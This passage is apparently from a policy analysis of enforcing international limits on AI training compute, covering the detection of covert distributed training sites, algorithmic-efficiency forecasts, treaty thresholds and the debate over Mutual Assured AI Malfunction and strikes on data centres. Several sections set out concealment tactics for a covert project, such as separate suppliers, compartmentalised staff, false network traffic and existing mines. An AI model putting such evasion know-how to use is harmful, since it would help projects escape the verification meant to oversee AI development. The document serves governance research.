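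If an attacker found and destroyed eight of ten sites, the remaining two would take about five times as long to do the same work. Destroying only three sites on day 60 of a 100-day run would delay it by about 17 days, because the other seven would need about 57 days to finish the remaining 40 days of work. With DiLoCo, every site also holds a full copy of the model, so even a single surviving site could preserve the training progress up to its latest update.

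The result depends heavily on the chance of finding each site.

| Chance of finding each site | Chance of finding none | Chance of finding eight or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | Less than 0.001% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 17% |
| 90% | Almost zero | 93% |

An attacker who wanted an even chance of finding eight sites would need about a 74% chance of finding each one. An enforcer who only wanted proof of cheating, perhaps to impose sanctions or demand inspections, would have much better odds, because one site might be enough.

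Spreading training over ten sites makes it easier to hide only if each site is far harder to find than a single site would be. A single site with a 30% chance of discovery stays hidden 70% of the time. For all ten sites to have the same chance of staying hidden, the operator would have to keep the risk at each one to about 3.5%. That might be possible if splitting the project cut each site's power draw from 38 MW to 6 MW, but it would be much harder if each site still drew 59 MW.

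### When one clue exposes every site

The searches would not be fully independent, because the ten sites belong to one project. The same front company might buy electrical transformers for all of them, or the same specialists might travel between them to fix faults. A single purchasing official or network engineer could know every address.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared clue exposes all ten sites. To keep the overall chance of finding each site at 30%, the chance of finding it without that clue has to fall to 12.5%.

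| | Independent searches | 20% chance of a shared clue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding none | 2.8% | 21% |
| Chance of finding eight or more | 0.2% | 20% |

Shared clues make the project more likely to stay completely hidden, but also more likely to lose nearly everything. An attacker has a strong reason to look for people and records that connect the sites instead of inspecting buildings one by one.

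The public runs show how such connections arise. Lidin and colleagues had every participant upload its changes to the same commercial storage service, Cloudflare R2. They also used public blockchain records to count at least 70 participants during the run. In the Pluralis run, one program admitted every machine and assigned its work. A covert project would avoid public records, but its sites would still need to receive instructions on where to send their changes.

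The operator could limit the damage by using separate suppliers and telling each site's staff nothing about the others. Technicians don't need to know where the other sites are to replace a broken chip. Withholding this information would probably work less well with the project's leaders, who have to divide the chips, money and data among the sites.

An attacker who found one site might watch it instead of striking immediately. Deliveries, staff and network connections could lead to the other sites, whereas an early strike would warn their operators. But if tracing the other sites took 50 days, half of a 100-day training run would be over.

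### Would the network traffic give the sites away?

The volume of traffic between sites probably wouldn't be enough to identify them. Douillard reports that, in simulation, training across eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits per second with the new method, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Ordinary businesses can buy connections of 10 gigabits per second. Encryption would also hide the content of the traffic from anyone who intercepted it.

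Covenant-72B needed even less bandwidth. By a rough calculation, each site uploaded about 2 gigabytes per round, or 12 megabits per second on average, and downloaded up to 19 times as much from the others. At the reported limit of 500 megabits per second, those downloads should have taken about ten minutes, but they took 70 seconds, so the limit may apply to each chip instead of each site. Even eight times that limit would be 4 gigabits per second, which an office park or a hospital group could plausibly use.

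The timing of the traffic might be more revealing. If ten buildings exchange bursts of encrypted data every 21 minutes for months, an intelligence service that can see all their connections might notice. Streaming the changes continuously would remove the bursts, and false traffic could disguise any remaining pattern. Traffic analysis would probably be most useful after searchers had found one site, because they could then look for the places it communicated with.

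Needing links between sites puts distributed training at a disadvantage to a single secret site, which could stay off every outside network. Couriers would be a poor substitute for those links. At INTELLECT-1's pace, the 500 local steps between exchanges would take a little over three hours, so couriers would have to carry drives between cities several times a day. Exchanging data much less often would make this easier but would probably produce a worse model. Dedicated fibre would be harder for outsiders to intercept, but laying it would require long trenches.

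### Other costs and benefits for the operator

More sites also need more people. If 600 people knew what the ten sites were for, instead of the 300 in the earlier example, the chance that somebody talks within a year would rise from 26% to 45%. The operator would also have to protect all ten sites and buy spare parts for each. Epoch AI lists further difficulties, including more points of failure, more complicated software and the need for skilled workers at every site.

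In return, the operator can use whatever chips are available. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained one model on two types of Google chip. The slowest group of chips ran up to 18% behind the fastest, even before the researchers added further variation. This approach would suit a project whose smuggled chips came in small batches of different types.

The operator might also borrow idle chips from declared data centres. In the same paper's tests on a model with 2 billion weights, doubling the number of chip groups for part of the run cut training time by 25%. The chips would return to ordinary work afterwards, so a strike on the data centre would mostly destroy civilian equipment.

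### How treaty drafters respond

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes big companies that train across several of their own clusters from communities that train over the internet. Governments can regulate the companies fairly easily, because there are few of them and their data centres are large. A covert state project could combine the communities' small sites with the companies' money and discipline.

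*Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes ruling out hidden data centres and "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" as part of verification. To find them, it relies on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, with satellite images as a supplement. It warns that the value of whistleblowers depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Dispersal would help verifiers by adding accomplices. At known sites, devices that intercept data between chips could also reveal undeclared work, including part of a distributed training run.

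Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Most useful covert sites would exceed that limit, but some distributed runs could stay within it. INTELLECT-1's nodes had eight H100s each, half the limit. On the assumptions above, fewer than 40 rooms with 16 H100s each could exceed the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and each room would draw only about 21 kW. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 11,000 such rooms, which would be extremely hard to organise in secret. The treaty would also track the chips themselves, because dispersal doesn't reduce the number a project needs.

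The draft would also restrict research that endangers verification, which would plausibly include better methods for training across small, scattered clusters. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Inspectors would also check that permitted runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only approved methods, so a developer could not openly test a new form of distributed training at that scale.

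Such a ban could slow further progress, but it could not undo what has already been published. Pluralis has released its code, and several papers describe DiLoCo in enough detail for a competent team to reproduce it. Companies would also have a legitimate reason to object, because the same methods keep large training runs going when chips fail and allow those runs to use older hardware. Drafters would have to decide whether to allow that work inside monitored data centres, where it could still produce techniques useful to a covert project.

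## What happens as the same capability needs less compute?

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a training run needs, which spreading the run over many buildings does not. If recent trends continue, a model that takes a 130 MW site to train today might need only a 10 MW site in one to two and a half years. At about that size, satellites start to miss even data centres that nobody has tried to hide. However, the estimates behind this forecast vary enormously, and the site a project needs would shrink much more slowly if it had no access to new chips and new research.

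### Better algorithms, better chips and bigger runs

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, so as it rises, developers can reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. The usual estimates also count improvements in training data, so "algorithmic" is slightly misleading. Newer chips also do more computing per watt. Both trends shrink the site needed to reach a fixed capability, such as that of an existing model.

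Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Even if chips became 1.6 times more efficient each year, the electricity needed for such a run would roughly triple annually. The growth may not be steady, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that capabilities improved in the year before its publication without much growth in training compute.

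The site needed to train the world's best model is therefore becoming easier to see, while the one needed to match last year's best is becoming harder. A government that only wants to stop a rival from taking the lead can concentrate on the giant sites. A government that wants to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability has to search for ever smaller sites.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

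Most estimates come from comparing models released at different times. In 2024, Anson Ho and several co-authors compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that the compute needed for a given performance fell by about a factor of 3 each year. Their statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI article, now calls this assumption "clearly false" and reports a critic's argument that the true growth rate of efficiency could be up to nine times slower.

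A later estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then had to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. For this they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe but differ in compute. The calculation is:

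annual reduction in compute = e^(b ÷ k)

Here b is the capability that models gain in a year if compute stays the same, and k measures how much capability rises with compute. With the central values, 0.297 and 0.168, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. The range is 1 to 50, mainly because k is uncertain and small changes in it greatly affect the result. The estimate is about 4 for one Llama family and about 20 for another, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

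The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that set successive records for using the least compute. The median result is a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold.

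In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimates of how fast compute requirements fall ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year for individual capability levels, which led one reader to call the method unreliable. The reader also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. Removing them left the median at 16 and lowered the average to 44, and the reader withdrew this second objection. The post's overall forecast for the following year was 20 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

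Newer estimates of the yearly efficiency gain still disagree. Epoch AI's article reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 2024 estimate with two others, and all three are around 3- or 4-fold, although one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

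Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Gundlach's figure leaves out improvements in data, which Epoch AI suspects account for most of the progress. The estimates for catching up also include gains from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute used to train the larger model. Estimates usually leave out the larger model's compute.

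The highest rates are therefore most relevant to a covert group copying an existing capability, especially if it can use the original model to produce training data. They are less relevant to a group trying to build something unprecedented, which would have nothing to copy. For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three to ten each year, but the evidence does not rule out much slower or faster progress.

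### Do small projects get the same gains?

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency in small runs, even after adding other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested. The 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

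The biggest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to the much larger runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to this change and another 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between model size and training data. Everything else they included contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold.

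This might help enforcers, because a limit on compute would also limit what a covert project could gain from new algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the idea with an extreme model:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose a project wants a capability of 100. If its algorithms have a quality of 2, it needs 50 units of training compute. If their quality rises to 10, the project needs 10 units. If their quality then rises to 1,000, it still needs 10 units, so better algorithms no longer shrink the site.

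Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp limit, and the evidence for a more gradual one is weaker than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues used no more than about 10^18 FLOP in their experiments, whereas a covert 10 MW site could complete about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to benefit from many of the methods that fail to help tiny models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because their runs kept growing. If a treaty capped compute, researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that need less of it.

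### How quickly could a site shrink?

The effects of better algorithms and better chips multiply:

power needed after t years = initial power ÷ (g × h)^t

Here g is the annual gain from algorithms and h is the annual gain in computing per watt. A training run that occupies 100,000 H100s for 100 days takes about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and needs a 130 MW site. With g = 3 and the same chips (h = 1), the site needed for the same capability would shrink to 43 MW after one year, 14 MW after two and 10 MW after 2.3 years.

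The table shows how long the site would take to fall from 130 MW to 10 MW at other rates.

| Gain from algorithms per year (g) | Basis for the rate | With the same chips (h = 1) | With newer chips (h = 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Illustration of limits on research | 6.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 3 | The 2024 study | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |
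| 16 | MIRI's median for catching up | 0.9 years | 0.8 years |

The value of 1.6 for chips is an assumption, close to the rate that Epoch AI's projection for Google's Omaha site implies. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would suggest a slower rate of about 1.4.

A covert project benefits from newer chips only if it can get them. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, the project would have to keep using its old ones, and the column for h = 1 would apply. The other column would better describe a state with its own secret supply of chips.

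The table also shows that limits on chips and research work better together. With g = 3 and h = 1.6, the site reaches 10 MW in 1.6 years. Cutting off new chips extends this to 2.3 years, slowing research to g = 1.5 extends it to 2.9 years, and doing both extends it to 6.3 years.

Stretching the same run from 100 days to a year would cut the initial 130 MW to about 36 MW, the same reduction that 14 months of progress would bring at g = 3.

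### What treaties would forbid and what searchers could see

Treaty drafters disagree by a factor of 1,000 about the largest training run to allow. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with explicit limits: the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The next table assumes a 100-day run, as before. The costs cover only the chips, at Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

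| Proposal | Forbids runs above | H100s needed | Power | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | about 290 | 0.4 MW | $9 million |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | about 2,900 | 3.8 MW | $90 million |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | about 290,000 | 380 MW | $9 billion |

Few organisations could afford a site for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, let alone hide it. A medium-sized company could buy the chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP and operate them in an ordinary commercial building.

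A high limit is therefore easier to enforce but becomes outdated sooner. If g = 3, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^26 after about two years and 10^24 after about six. By then, a developer could reach it without breaking any limit of 10^25 FLOP or more. Drafters would have to keep lowering the limit to forbid the same capability, and each reduction would make violations harder to detect.

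Even the strictest limit, 10^24 FLOP, may not keep up as training needs less compute. Scher and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, both close to the frontier in 2025, were trained with only about 4 and 5 times that much. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also above the limit. In the discussion of MIRI's estimate, the reader who doubted its method expected a model trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the limit, to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's test score within a year.

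Two of the proposals also limit a cluster's speed, which makes slow violations harder. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would forbid clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. A cluster at that limit would draw about 13 MW and need almost eight years to complete 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, which corresponds to about 130 MW. A 13 MW cluster is close to the smallest data centre that anyone has shown satellites can reliably recognise, but the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would also have to fall as algorithms improved.

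### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten apply the idea of a breaking point to every enforcement policy, not just detection. A policy's enforcement breaking point is the compute limit, or an equivalent measure, at which the policy stops working. Satellite detection can reach its breaking point even if the satellites don't get worse, because better algorithms shrink the sites they have to find.

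Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail. Inspectors at a declared site can check each chip, so a lower limit makes their work more expensive but not impossible. Governments can also keep tracking new chips as they leave the factory, although thieves would need to steal fewer of them. If the compute requirements fell far enough, someone could build a secret chip factory. But the factory would be bigger than the data centre it supplied, so the data centre would become too hard to find before the factory did.

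This order seems right, and active concealment would make the search for hidden chips fail even sooner. The number of innocent candidates also grows as the limit falls. If roughly 800 data centres exceed 10 MW and 20,000 exceed 0.1 MW, both within the ranges Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023, lowering the limit from 10 MW to 0.1 MW makes each candidate 25 times less likely at the outset to be the covert facility.

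As covert facilities get smaller, force probably stops being a realistic option before inspections do, because bombing a building takes much stronger evidence than inspecting it. A treaty might therefore still be enforceable through inspections after that point.

Peter Barnett of MIRI argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. At g = 3, a run that needs 29,000 H100s today would need one after about nine years. That is a very long extrapolation, and the work of Gundlach and colleagues gives a reason to doubt it. But Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so governments could not easily make an old limit effective again after discovering that it had become too high.

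### What could keep a hidden project behind?

A covert group can use only the methods it knows about, and leading companies keep many of theirs secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that secrecy could greatly slow smaller developers, but argues that they still catch up in the long run if at least some improvements spread to everyone. If a group learned of each method a year late, its site would drop to 10 MW after 3.3 years instead of 2.3, assuming g = 3 and no new chips. If it never learned of half the improvements, g would fall to about 1.7 and the site would take 4.7 years to reach 10 MW. Secrecy would do less to slow a state that could spy on the leading companies or already had some of them on its territory.

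The final training run is also only part of the work. Developers test many ideas first, and Epoch AI cites a researcher who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as saying that many look good at small scale but not at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues similarly argue that limits on compute make new methods harder to discover as well as to use. If experiments and failed attempts took four times as much compute as the final run, a 3.8 MW site that could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 100 days would need 500 days for the whole project, giving searchers five times as long to find it.

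This protection is strongest when the group has to invent something. A group that copies a published recipe can skip many of the experiments, and it could run the small ones legally. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, and an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could finish a run just under that limit in about 18 days.

Limits on research could slow the decline in the compute needed, for everyone. Barnett thinks some limits would probably be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. They would be easier to enforce because there are few capable researchers, but some researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may not let inspectors into classified programmes. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, interviewing human researchers would achieve much less.

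Nobody knows how much a research ban would slow progress, so the value of 1.5 in the table is illustrative. A covert group could still use methods published before the ban. If Epoch AI is right about the importance of data, the ban might also have to cover ordinary commercial work, such as filtering text or writing practice tasks for models. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work, though that effect could determine how long their detection methods remain useful.

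In Plan A, the AI Futures Project counts on lawful AI having a large lead. That lead might prevent a covert project from dominating other countries, but some capabilities would still be dangerous. Epoch AI's article gives the example of models that can help novices develop biological weapons. If the compute needed to train them keeps falling, novices could eventually train such models themselves, no matter how good the best lawful models are.

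Lawful AI's lead over covert projects would also shrink if a treaty froze lawful AI. A covert project with one two-hundredth of the compute that went into the best lawful model could match that model after about five years if the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year (g = 3). It would need about 13 years if the yearly factor were 1.5 (g = 1.5).

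## Against which states could force be used, and would the result last?

Force is a realistic option mainly against weak states, and even there it might only delay a determined project. A nuclear-armed state could retaliate against the attacker's own territory, and the two countries most capable of building dangerous AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Past strikes on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, but Iraq responded to a similar attack in 1981 by starting a secret weapons programme.

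### What the host state could do in return

The table groups holdouts (states that refuse to accept limits on AI) by how they could respond to a strike. The last column lists the hardest of the four steps: finding the site, being sure what it is, disabling it, and keeping the project from recovering.

| Host of the covert facility | Likely response to a strike | Hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| A weak state | Protests, perhaps cyberattacks or terrorism | Being sure what the site is |
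| A state with strong air defences | Missiles and drones aimed at the attacker's bases and partners | Disabling the site, and doing it again after repairs |
| An ally of a nuclear power | An appeal to its ally for military help or new equipment | Keeping the project from recovering, if the ally helps |
| A nuclear power | Attacks on the attacker's own territory | Disabling the site without starting a major war |

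A weak state has few large electrical loads and imports all its AI chips, so searchers would have few sites to check. In the earlier example, a country had 10,000 candidate sites, and a site that passed two tests had a 46% chance of being the covert facility. With only 50 candidates, a site that passed just the first test would have a 66% chance. But an attacker may accept weak evidence when the victim of a mistake can't retaliate. Sudan could do very little after the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa factory based on a disputed soil sample.

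A weak state may also be hosting a foreign-owned project. Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, for example, were American property. Bombing a Chinese-owned site in a small country would similarly create a dispute with China.

Iran shows that a stronger state without nuclear weapons can still retaliate. Its air defences failed within days in June 2025, but it kept many of its missiles and drones. After it was attacked in February 2026, it hit American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East, according to the Modern War Institute article. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* includes the damage to three Amazon sites in that response. A coalition that bombed a covert 10 MW facility could therefore lose much larger data centres of its own.

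If the host is an ally of a nuclear power, the outcome depends on what that power wants. Russia might defend Belarus, or at least send it new chips and electrical transformers. But a nuclear power that supported the limits on AI could put more pressure on its ally than any outsider, and might make a strike unnecessary. The United States and China would both be in that position under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

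Governments have been very cautious about attacking a major power's strategic programmes. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear facilities before it had a bomb. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first nuclear weapon the following month.

Attacks on a nuclear power's territory do not always lead to nuclear war. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other's air bases and stopped after four days. The following month Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers. However, these attacks took place during existing conflicts, and neither was an attempt to decide which country would lead in a technology. A government that believed its AI project was essential to its survival might respond more strongly.

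### The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nuclear powers can nevertheless restrain each other's AI projects. Their case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has four main premises:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone.
2. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project instead of waiting to see which happened.
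3. They would be able to, because such a project needs enormous data centres that the owner cannot defend.
4. A state that expected sabotage would not make a bid for dominance in the first place.

Physical strikes have a limited role in this argument. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder with five levels of increasingly severe action. The first three are spying, covert sabotage (such as making chips fail more often) and open cyberattacks. The fourth is strikes on data centres or their power plants, and the fifth is a wider conflict, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical strikes "likely unnecessary", so evidence that strikes would fail would weaken MAIM without refuting it.

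The third premise matters most for strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues say nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre and fly at more than five times the speed of sound. They think building underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Since an ordinary data centre takes 18 to 30 months to build, an underground one would take 4.5 to 12.5 years. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and it would be very hard to enlarge later if the AI needed ten times as many chips.

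This argument is persuasive for the world's largest AI project but much less so for a covert facility. A state could put a 25 MW cluster in an existing mine without digging new halls, or divide a training run among buildings that nobody recognises as data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly have in mind a visible race between superpowers. A state cheating on a treaty that banned large training runs would have good reason to avoid the kind of site they describe.

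Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to keep their AI projects vulnerable to attack. They compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would still fear the other's weapons. An AI version would discourage states from fortifying data centres and encourage them to build in remote areas, where a strike would kill fewer people. It would also need inspections, partly to prevent attacks on data centres that only serve ordinary customers.

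### Can rivals see what they need to stop?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that states cannot observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. He identifies four problems:

- Chips and data centres are visible but imperfect signs of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model, which it had developed with much less infrastructure than comparable American models.
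- A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies can detect and confirm it.
- Work spread over many laboratories and sites would stretch those agencies' resources.
- The spying that MAIM requires could look like an attempt to steal the technology, and might itself cause a crisis.

Arnold worries that a country could see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. He also worries that it could miss a new method and do nothing until the rival had won. He thinks this uncertainty could make both sides more aggressive, because each would know that the other might strike first if it suspected a breakthrough.

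The four problems affect strikes in different ways. A new algorithm inside a known data centre makes it harder to decide when to attack, but the attacker still knows where to strike. If a project is spread over hidden sites, the attacker has to find them first. Better spying could help with both problems, though Arnold expects American agencies to have a harder time in China than Chinese agencies have in the United States, where security at many AI laboratories is poor.

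In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree that poor visibility increases the risk of conflict. They argue that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself, so governments would face it with or without MAIM. Their plan would reduce it through inspections and regular communication.

That is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy, because MAIM should be compared with a race that has no inspections. But someone planning a strike still has to find the covert facility, even if it would be just as hard to find under a different policy. The inspections would also cover only the sites that a state let inspectors see, unless the agreement allowed them to visit suspicious buildings elsewhere.

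Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the worry about speed by focusing on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They say that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. If they are right, rivals would have time to sabotage a known site. A covert facility would be harder to stop in time, because an intelligence service with a 20% chance of finding it each year would have only about a 10% chance of finding it in six months.

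### Is the threat believable?

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make this threat effective and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. For example, a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies a war. A nuclear strike would also almost certainly devastate a city, while a strike on a data centre might only move the work elsewhere.

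Their most serious objection to physical strikes is that the target can deter them. They cite the Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to expect at least as strong a reaction if it fired missiles at an American data centre. Its leaders might decide that accepting American dominance was less dangerous than risking nuclear war.

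Wildeford and Delaney also describe a strategy for resisting MAIM. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, make its data centres harder to damage and conceal how far its research had advanced. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. If two states both adopted it, each would have strong reasons to build covert facilities.

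Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these comparisons apply the wrong standard to MAIM. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds. An attacker therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. The risk of sabotage could also discourage a project even if the target couldn't identify the saboteur.

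The reply answers the objection about surviving a first strike. Its answer about attribution works for covert sabotage but is less useful for missiles, because radar and satellites would usually show where they came from. Above all, striking first doesn't protect the attacker from retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would come to see a bid for dominance as aggression and accept sabotage as self-defence. That argument might convince other governments, but the target would still have the weapons to retaliate.

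MAIM's defenders have a better answer to the complaint that its limits are unclear. MAIM names one specific limit, an intelligence recursion, and deterrence can work without precise boundaries. The United States has hinted that it might use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has shut down the US electricity grid. But a vague threat seems better suited to deterring actions that everyone would notice. A state that hides its AI work can hope that nobody will find out it crossed the limit.

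### Would a state give up rather than risk a strike?

Some critics doubt that even a credible threat of force would stop a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an argument by Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND that such a state might as well pursue its AI project, since giving it up would mean losing it just as surely as having it bombed.

The trade-off can be written as a rule. A state gains from trying if

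chance of success × value of success > chance of being stopped × extra cost of being stopped

The extra loss is what the state loses beyond the project it would otherwise have abandoned, including money already spent and damage from the attack. If that loss is zero, attempting the project is worthwhile for the state at any chance of success. In the earlier illustration, an attacker with an 80% chance at each of four steps stopped the project 41% of the time. At those odds, the extra loss would have to be at least 1.4 times the value of success to deter the state. If the attacker could stop the project 90% of the time, an extra loss of about a ninth of that value would be enough.

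Losing one data centre would probably not deter a government that expects superintelligence to give it permanent dominance. The fifth level of the escalation ladder might, because it threatens other things the government cares about. An attacker could carry out such a threat without locating the covert facility, as long as it had convincing evidence that the project existed. Concealment would therefore be less useful, but the punishment could start the war that a limited strike was supposed to avoid.

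Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would still be useful if a state kept going, because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These are benefits in an open race, but a covert project would reveal much less because outsiders could not see the state refusing to negotiate.

### What the draft treaty says about enforcement

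The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues uses force more selectively than a system in which any rival may attack. Its overview of enforcement measures starts with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed by sanctions and visa bans, and ends with "Disrupt ASI [artificial superintelligence] development if needed". That phrase could cover anything from a cyberattack to an air strike.

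An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by these two countries could persuade almost every other country to join, and could suppress dangerous projects in those that refused. This is plausible for most holdouts. A state that faced both superpowers would have trouble buying chips and would have no protector as strong as either of them.

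The arrangement offers less protection if the United States or China cheats. Both would be represented on the council, so it could hardly order an attack on either, and enforcement would depend on the other acting alone. The two would then be back to the problem Wildeford and Delaney describe, in which each side can threaten the other's data centres but neither can attack them without risking a nuclear war.

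Russia is another difficult case, because it has a large nuclear arsenal but far less AI computing capacity than the United States or China. The coalition would be wise to rely on chip controls there, since they don't require attacking a nuclear power. The controls would be less effective against chips Russia already had, and a small project would need fewer chips each year as algorithms improved.

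### What *Superpowers and AGI* recommends

*Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, considers what the United States and China might do if artificial general intelligence (AGI) were close or already existed. It doesn't predict whether anyone will build AGI. Newspapers presented the report as a proposal to bomb China.

The paper makes nine recommendations, none of which is to carry out a strike. One is an exercise in which officials would rehearse intervening against a Chinese project. Another is to open diplomatic channels with allies and China, with AGI on the agenda. A third is to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

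OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards whose text is labelled as AI-generated, goes further than the report's recommendation. An exercise might just as easily persuade officials that a strike was a bad idea. The report does discuss strikes as a last and most dangerous option, however, and TechRadar quotes the report's view that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

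Stokes also questions the first premise of MAIM. He argues that AGI would not automatically give a country geopolitical dominance, because the country would still have to turn it into useful products and weapons at a reasonable cost. He adds that AGI may arrive gradually and be hard to observe. If he is right, a government might never reach a moment when an attack was clearly necessary.

Stokes urged American agencies to work out what intelligence would justify such measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, responded that striking Chinese data centres because of how they might be used later would be "the height of recklessness".

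China's state-run Global Times responded furiously in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, comparing talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and saying China would not let "this fantasy" succeed. It also noted that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later worked in the White House, and suggested that the idea might likewise make its way into official policy. The editorial doesn't say how China would retaliate, but it shows that even a recommendation to rehearse a decision can look like preparation for war. This is awkward for MAIM, under which states are supposed to make their threats clear in advance.

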